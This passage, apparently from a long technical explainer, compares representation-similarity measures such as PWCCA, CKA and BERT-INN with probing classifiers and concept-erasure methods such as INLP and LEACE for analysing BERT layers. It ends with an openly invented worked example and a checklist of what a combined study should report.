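Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA and found that changing the seed mattered much less than changing the training objective. The study behind the layer-7 result compared the effect of the seed with something else, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Voita and colleagues compared separately trained models. Noise in the small components lowers the similarity score between any two such models, whether or not they share an objective, so the extra distance between models with different objectives is still visible. Ding and colleagues compared the effect of changing the seed with the effect of moving between layers of one model, which share much of the same noise. As measured by PWCCA, a new seed can therefore change a layer more than moving several layers does, but less than a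 new objective does.

The researcher's two models share a pretraining run, so many of their small components probably match. A second fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights is therefore a fairer baseline than two unrelated pretraining seeds, which would be too lenient.

### Aligning seeds with a nonlinear map

Linear measures may also exaggerate the difference between seeds. If two BERTs encode the same information, but along curves in one and straight lines in the other, no linear map will match them. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with BERT-INN, an invertible neural network that learns to map one model's sentence vectors to another's. Each layer leaves some of a vector's 768 numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the rest. Every step can be reversed exactly, so the map loses no information. The distance that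 remains after the mapping measures how dissimilar the two models are.

Ren and colleagues applied it to all 25 MultiBERTs, which differ only in seed. The remaining distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12, and reached 0.12 after fine-tuning. They also concluded that attention weights vary far less between seeds, because the distances for attention weights were around 0.0003. But attention weights and hidden vectors are on different scales, so their distances can't be compared directly.

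BERT-INN produced smaller distances than the linear methods on all three datasets. But on the MNLI training sentences, the distance was larger for linear regression (0.100) than for PWCCA (0.055), even though least-squares regression should have the smallest training error of any linear map. The methods were probably not measured in the same way.

Ren and colleagues ran a more direct test on fine-tuned models. They replaced one model's last-layer vectors with mapped vectors from another and left the first model's classifier unchanged. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, accuracy was 75.8% with BERT-INN and 37.2% with linear regression. An ordinary neural network, whose maps need not be reversible, matched the target vectors more closely than BERT-INN did (0.037 against 0.046), but accuracy with its vectors was only 29.6%. A small distance between two sets of vectors therefore doesn't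 guarantee that a classifier can use them interchangeably.

Ren and colleagues concluded that before interpreting a probe, researchers should check whether models with different seeds have matching representations and, if they don't, repeat the probe on several of the models. According to the measurements in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, this matters most for the upper layers of fine-tuned models. Repeating a probe on the 25 MultiBERTs takes fairly little compute because they are already pretrained.

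Two representations can match perfectly under BERT-INN and still give linear probes different scores. For example, BERT-INN uses steps like the map from $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. A linear probe can separate the points whose original coordinates satisfy $y + x^2 > 1$ from the rest after this map but not before it, because the original boundary is a curve. Perfect canonical correlations do guarantee that the best linear probes agree, so CCA remains the more relevant measure for someone who uses linear probes.

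*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* compares the parameters of two seeds instead of their vectors.

The 2022 paper expresses each parameter vector of two MultiBERTs in terms of the tokens in their shared vocabulary. Correlating the results matches the two models' layers by depth. Without this translation, the matching looks random, as one would expect if models trained from different seeds do similar work in the same layers but have differently arranged neurons.

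### Does multilingual BERT have a shared space?

In at least one dispute, changing the similarity measure reversed the conclusion. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) has the same design as BERT but is pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. After fine-tuning on labelled English examples, it can often do the same task in other languages. A natural explanation is that it represents sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever their language.

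Singh and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing mBERT's vectors for sentences and their translations. The similarity fell from the lower layers to the higher ones, and they concluded that mBERT is "not an Interlingua", meaning it has no common representation for all languages. In 2021 Muller and colleagues found instead that translations were more alike in the deeper layers than in the first ones. They supported this with a probing task and layer-by-layer ablation.

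Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the conflict to two choices, the similarity measure and the vector it was applied to. Singh and colleagues had used PWCCA on the vector of the marker that opens every input, while Muller and colleagues had used CKA on the average of all the token vectors. Del and Fishel tried both vectors with PWCCA, CKA and SVCCA on 10,000 sentence pairs for each of five languages matched with English. Similarity fell with depth only when they applied PWCCA to the marker vector. Changing either choice made similarity rise with depth, though less with PWCCA than with the other measures.

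To decide which result to trust, they ran a test that doesn't use any of these measures. For each English sentence, they found the closest of the 10,000 sentences in the other language and checked whether it was the translation. With the marker vector, it almost never was in layers 0 to 4, where PWCCA had given the highest similarity. In those layers, the marker vectors of unrelated sentences were also nearly parallel. Averaged token vectors did much better, and in the later layers their accuracy was about 0.3 higher than the marker vector's.

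So the high PWCCA scores in the low layers can't reflect shared meaning. Del and Fishel explained that mBERT's pretraining uses the marker to represent the input only at the last layer, and that in lower layers it is little more than an ordinary token. The choice of measure probably affects the scores here as it did in the deletion test. CKA depends mostly on large components, and Del and Fishel limited SVCCA to 20 correlations, whereas PWCCA also gives weight to many small components.

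The matching test and successful transfer both support a shared space, but the degree of sharing varies by layer and language. Del and Fishel used CKA to compare 378 pairs of languages in mBERT and in XLM-R, a newer multilingual model. Most languages were similar in the middle layers, but Urdu and Hindi were exceptions, and possibly Swahili and Thai. A plot of five languages showed German, French and English mixing in the middle layers and separating again in the last ones. The later separation fits the account of Voita and colleagues, in which the top layers of a masked language model have to recover particular tokens, which usually belong to a particular language.

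### Benchmarks of similarity measures since 2024

In the largest comparison so far, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 similarity measures with six tests on language, image and graph models. The BERT models were MultiBERTs fine-tuned on SST-2 or MNLI, and the comparisons usually used the last hidden layer.

In two of the tests, a good measure gives larger distances between models that differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests check whether it can separate groups of models by their training data: correct or random labels, the presence of an artificial cue that gives away the answer, and different amounts of altered text. The last test checks whether nearby layers of a model are more similar than distant ones. These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2, where higher is better:

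| Measure | Accuracy gap | Prediction gap | Random labels | Artificial cue | Altered text | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, normalised | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
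| GULP | −0.36 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

PWCCA ordered the layers of a single model perfectly but did badly at comparing different models, much as in the layer-7 test. CKA ranked best overall across all the language tests. Klabunde and colleagues recommend it for language models, along with distance correlation, a related measure based on distances. No measure did well on every test, and even CKA's scores for BERT were unrelated to differences in accuracy.

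Sample size probably explains part of PWCCA's failure. The SST-2 validation set has only 872 sentences, each represented by one vector of 768 numbers. Any two layers must therefore share at least 665 directions after centring, even if they are unrelated, so at least 665 of their 768 canonical correlations equal 1 and the score can vary only slightly. SVCCA avoids most of this problem by discarding small components first. The result is a good reason not to use PWCCA on a few hundred sentence vectors, but it is weak evidence about CCA on 100,000 tokens.

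Preprocessing also mattered. On the random-label test, Klabunde and colleagues found that a version of Procrustes distance that keeps each representation's overall size scored 0.86, while the normalised version scored 0.49. Models trained on random labels apparently differ in the scale of their vectors, which normalisation removes.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, May 2026) proposes AD-CKA, a method that compares several layers at once. It turns the similarities between sentences at each layer into the probabilities of a random walk from sentence to sentence. It then multiplies the resulting probability tables across layers, which gives more weight to pairs of sentences that stay connected throughout, and uses CKA to compare the combined tables of two networks. For BERT on SST-2, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the accuracy gap, the best of any measure tested, compared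 with −0.06 for ordinary CKA. Its correlation with the prediction gap was lower than ordinary CKA's, at 0.40 compared with 0.48.

AD-CKA also did better on Ding and colleagues' two hardest tests, with correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers. (These appear to be Spearman correlations, although Khandait and Gerken's table has the two headings reversed.) But Khandait and Gerken compare AD-CKA with single-layer figures averaged over all eight layers. In Ding and colleagues' appendix, CKA on layer 6 alone reached 0.26 on the numerical test. The best choice of layers for AD-CKA also differed between tests, and someone with a new model wouldn't know in advance which to pick.

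Neither benchmark includes a probe for part of speech or syntax. The researcher also couldn't use AD-CKA to find out what happened to layer 6, because it merges the layers before comparing them. For a single layer, the tests on BERT support reporting Procrustes distance or CKA alongside CCA.

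## What to do when the two methods disagree

The researcher may find that CCA shows a large change in layer 6 after fine-tuning while the part-of-speech probe does as well as before, or that the layer looks the same under CCA while the probe does worse. Both results are mathematically possible, but faults in the set-up can also produce them. She should check for faults first, because those checks take little effort, and intervene in the model only if the disagreement remains.

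### Four possible outcomes

In the table below, "high" means that the pretrained and fine-tuned layers are about as similar as the same layer in two fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed. "Changed" means that the probe's score moved by more than it varies between training runs.

| Similarity | Probe score | What it supports | Likely artefacts | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unchanged | Fine-tuning left both the layer and the property largely alone on this text | Too few rows or an oversized column inflates the similarity; the probe relies on memorised words | Repeat both on text from the fine-tuning task |
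| High | Changed | The property lies along a few directions that fine-tuning altered or rescaled | CKA and SVCCA miss small directions; a regularised probe reacts to scale | Weaken the probe's regularisation, then locate its score among the canonical directions |
| Low | Unchanged | Fine-tuning changed directions that the property does not need | Seed noise lowers CCA and PWCCA; the probe guesses tags from word identity | Compare two fine-tuning runs; train a probe on random labels |
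| Low | Changed | Fine-tuning reorganised the layer in a way that affected the property | Misaligned rows or a change of text can cause both results | Check the row order, then locate the probe's score and remove the property |

Merchant and colleagues found low similarity but nearly unchanged probe scores in the upper layers of BERT, so that combination needs no special explanation. High similarity with changed probe scores is more suspect, because the similarity score may not reflect the change.

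### Rerun both methods on the same words

The check that needs the least computation mostly uses matrices the researcher already has. She computes the similarity and trains the probe on exactly the same words, then recomputes the similarity with shuffled rows and trains a second probe on random word labels. She trains each probe with several random seeds. She also needs to fine-tune BERT a second time, but no other new models besides the probes.

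Using the same tokens for both methods matters because a few tokens can carry most of what a probe detects. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained probes on the average of all the token vectors in a sentence, then used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the answer. Accuracy at predicting sentence length fell from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last. In the higher layers, the main contributors were the full stop and the marker that ends the input, which still held some information about position after other tokens had lost it. A similarity score computed only on words would leave out the marker and therefore much of the information this probe used.

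In another task, the probe had to detect a swap of two neighbouring words. Mohebbi and colleagues used cosine distance to measure how far the swapped words' vectors moved, and found that this distance followed the probe's accuracy from layer to layer. In a 20-word sentence, an average over every word would mostly have reflected the 18 that stayed in place.

### Two conflicts that came from the set-up

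Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, got opposite answers from RSA and a classifier about whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and took the vector for *is* or *are* from the last layer of BERT-base. They also built three artificial representations from static GloVe word vectors. Each joined the verb's GloVe vector to that of one noun: the subject, the other noun in the sentence, or a random noun from outside it.

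They used RSA to compare BERT with each artificial representation on 100 samples of 200 sentences. The average similarity was 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for the random noun. In sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, the figures were 0.667, 0.651 and 0.600. The subject therefore influenced the verb's vector more than a noun closer to the verb did. Pronouns likewise resembled the noun they referred to more than another noun in the sentence.

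Lepori and McCoy joined BERT's vector for the verb to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence, and trained a logistic regression to predict from the pair whether that word was the subject. Its accuracy was 83.2% on the first kind of sentence and 86.6% on the second, about the same as the 83% and 87% it would have scored by always answering "no".

The form of the classifier explains much of this failure. Let $g$ be the GloVe vector and $h$ the verb's vector from BERT. The score is

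$$u^\top g + v^\top h + c,$$

so the verb's vector raises or lowers the scores of all the words in a sentence equally. To classify both nouns correctly in "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the classifier must give *doctors* a higher value of $u^\top g$ than *cars*. For "The cars by the doctors are ugly" it needs the reverse. It must therefore get at least one of the four nouns wrong, whatever BERT's vectors contain. With six candidate words per sentence, its accuracy on such mirrored pairs cannot exceed 11/12, or 92%.

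That limit is still above 83%, so the classifier's form does not explain the whole shortfall. But a classifier that cannot match a noun to a verb is a poor test of whether the verb's vector encodes its subject. A fairer probe would predict the subject from the verb's vector alone, or use a score such as $g^\top M h$, where a learned matrix $M$ lets the two vectors interact.

The RSA result is the better evidence, though it is modest. Half of each artificial vector represents the verb, which is why even the random noun scored 0.440. The 100 samples also came from fewer than 1,900 sentences, so most sentences appeared in several samples. The very small p-values show that the difference is stable within this corpus, but they do not guarantee the same result for ordinary English.

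In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) found a similar conflict in models of speech. They studied a Transformer and a recurrent network trained to transcribe speech, and another recurrent network trained to match spoken captions to images. They tested whether each model encoded phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and repeated every test on the same networks with random weights.

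When both methods were applied to single moments of speech in the Transformer, the classifier performed much better with trained weights than with random ones, but RSA gave low correlations and did not separate the trained model well from the random one. For the recurrent networks, training made only a small difference even to the classifier's performance. When Chrupała and colleagues averaged the vectors over whole utterances, both methods showed a clear effect of training in all three models.

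They suggested that RSA gave weak results because it used a yes-or-no variable, which recorded whether two moments had the same phoneme. Most pairs do not match, and this limits the correlation. If 5% of pairs match and the similarities between vectors follow a normal distribution, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.47, even when every matching pair is more similar than every non-matching pair. For whole utterances, they avoided this problem by using a graded measure of how similar two phoneme sequences were. This conflict, too, probably came from the set-up.

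A study of how recurrent networks encode phonemes recommended running every analysis on an untrained network as well, and not relying on a single method. Using only a classifier applied to activations from single moments would have led to the conclusion that training had little effect on this encoding.

They also checked whether a third factor could explain a high RSA score. Captions of similar images may use similar words, so they calculated how much the network's similarities helped to predict phoneme similarity after controlling for image similarity. The effect in the upper layers remained. For BERT, the researcher could control for word identity in the same way, by adding a variable for whether two tokens are the same word.

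### Locate the probe among the canonical directions

If the methods still disagree, the researcher next checks whether the old probe's noun score depends mainly on canonical directions with high or low correlations. This takes little more work than the first step. The weighted sum of the squared correlations then gives the share of the score that the fine-tuned layer can reproduce.

If most of the old probe's weight is on canonical directions with high correlations, the information it used is still present, and a drop in accuracy probably comes from regularisation or the new probe's training. If most of the weight is on directions with low correlations, fine-tuning removed the information the old probe used, though a new probe may still do well.

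Individual directions are unstable when their correlations are nearly equal, because CCA could mix them and fit the data almost as well. It is safer to report the total weight on all the directions in a band, such as those with squared correlations above 0.9, and to estimate those correlations on held-out sentences.

She can also compare what the two layers predict for the actual tags. Let $z$ be 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, centred, and let $P_X z$ and $P_Y z$ be the least-squares predictions of $z$ from the two layers. Harvey and colleagues call the inner product of two such predictions the decoding similarity for that target. Dividing it by the lengths of both gives

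$$s(z) = \frac{\langle P_X z, P_Y z\rangle}{\lVert P_X z\rVert\,\lVert P_Y z\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the two layers give nearly the same answer for every word, including the same mistakes. Two probes with equal accuracy can have a much lower value if they make mistakes on different words.

### Remove the property and test the predictions

Neither of these tests involves BERT's own output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the vectors and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

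"Amnesic Probing" uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove a property from the vectors in BERT-base's last layer. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions that the classifier used from every vector, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The paper repeats this until the newest classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. It then passes the altered vectors to the part of the model that predicts words.

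Deleting directions from BERT's representations can lower its accuracy regardless of what those directions encode, so the same number of random directions was deleted as a control. In a second control, the model was given the correct labels for the deleted property and its output layer was retrained. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop.

Before any removal, BERT's word prediction was 94% accurate. The results for visible words were:

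| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity types | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
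| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes easily detected phrase boundaries, scoring about 25 points higher than always guessing the most common answer, but removing the boundary information from the last layer did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much a property mattered for word prediction. Six properties are too few to measure that relationship well, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses a property at that layer.

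The 94% is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, accuracy was 57.0%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*.

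### How far to trust the removal

INLP often removes far more than the property. For dependency labels, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so very little was left. In the masked version, it removed 820 directions, which is more than 768 because the directions overlap. Accuracy was then 4.67% whether the removal was targeted or random.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per tag, running from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that tag. LEACE is a method that Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, and it also deletes at most one direction per tag. These are the word-prediction accuracies for visible words, where the intact model scored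 94.1%:

| Property removed | INLP (%) | Random, as many as INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) | Random, as many as the precise methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | about 94 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 | about 94 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 | about 94 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the more precise methods, targeted removal always did more damage, so the original conclusion about these three properties holds, but the effects are much smaller. Measured with LEACE, the effect of removing coarse part-of-speech information from the last layer is about 4 points of accuracy, compared with 32 in the original study.

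LEACE relies on a theorem that Belrose and colleagues proved. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every tag has the same average vector. The method achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \bar x).$$

Here $W$ rescales the layer so that its columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $W^{+}$ reverses this, and $\bar x$ is the average vector. The matrix $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with any tag, which are the directions CCA finds between the layer and the tag matrix. For 17 tags, LEACE therefore deletes at most 16 directions.

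The researcher's conclusion about layer 6 could depend on whether they use INLP or LEACE. When Belrose and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT-base at a time, INLP hurt the model most at layer 6, where it deleted 360 dimensions. LEACE deleted 17 and had only a mild effect until layer 8. Its effect was largest at layer 11.

A mild effect from removing part of speech at layer 6 does not prove that BERT doesn't use it there, since later layers may rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech tags from individual layers and probed the layers above. When the input words were not masked, removing the tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points.

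One option is to erase the property from every layer in turn, as Belrose and colleagues did for models that predict the next word. In Pythia-160m, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte, compared with 0.99 after random erasure. A model that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66, so the erasure probably removed more than part of speech.

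Erasing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gives weight to features other than the concept even in conditions chosen to favour the concept alone. Part of speech correlates strongly with word identity. English has few conjunctions, so deleting the average difference between conjunctions and other words also deletes some of the information about which word is present. This may explain some of the large losses on function words.

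The researcher can also change a property's value instead of deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between *locks* and *lock*. They changed whether BERT's vector encoded a singular or a plural subject, then used separate probes to measure how completely the grammatical number had changed and how well another property was preserved.

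In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other property. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push a vector from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, which favours using them for layer 6. Canby and colleagues counted a removal as complete only if their probe gave singular and plural equal probability, and they acknowledged that the probe had not been trained on vectors without grammatical number. Their test may therefore understate how well removal works, and it did not include mean projection or LEACE.

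The researcher's fine-tuned model no longer has to predict words, so the prediction to measure is sentiment. Freezing layer 6 during fine-tuning would instead test whether the layer had to change for the model to learn the task.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher has moved up to layer 11, which fine-tuning has probably changed more. Linear CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned layers is 0.96, but the part-of-speech probe's accuracy has fallen from 95.0% to 91.0%.

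She notices that she computed CKA on Wikipedia sentences but measured the probe's accuracy on film reviews. She recomputes CKA on 50,000 words of film reviews, with standardised columns, and gets 0.78, lower than the 0.90 between two fine-tuning runs. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.74, compared with 0.015 when the rows are shuffled. The similarity is therefore low, and the apparent conflict came from the choice of text and an oversized column.

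The drop in probe accuracy appears with every seed, so she divides the words by whether they ever take more than one tag:

| Probe accuracy (invented) | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Words that always have the same tag (70% of the text) | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Words that can have several tags (30%) | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Random word labels | 70.0 | 58.0 |

Most of the loss is on words whose tag can be predicted from the word alone, and random labels have also become harder to learn. This suggests that fine-tuning weakened the layer's information about which word is present but left the information BERT takes from context nearly intact.

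The canonical directions support this. The old noun score has 60% of its weight on directions with a squared correlation of about 0.95, 25% on directions near 0.70 and 15% on directions near 0.20. The fine-tuned layer can therefore reproduce $0.57 + 0.175 + 0.03$, or about 78%, of the score's variance. Along the poorly preserved directions, the score varies mainly between words and very little between occurrences of the same word.

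Finally, she uses LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from layer 11 of the fine-tuned model. Sentiment accuracy falls from 93.0% to 92.8%, compared with 92.9% when she deletes 16 random directions instead. The model's sentiment predictions therefore hardly depend on linearly readable part-of-speech information at this layer. They may still depend on it in earlier layers, where she has not intervened.

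### What a combined study should report

- The exact models and text, whether layer 0 is the embeddings, and how the study handled special markers and words of several tokens.
- The number of rows and columns, the formula of the similarity measure, and its value with and without the largest columns.
- The similarity after shuffling rows, and between two runs that differ only in seed.
- The probe's design, regularisation and data split, with scores from several seeds, on random labels and on an untrained model.
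- How much of the probe's score lies along well-preserved and poorly preserved canonical directions.
- For any removal, the method, the number of directions deleted, how well a new probe still does, and the damage from deleting as many random directions.
- Separate results for ordinary text and for text from the fine-tuning task.
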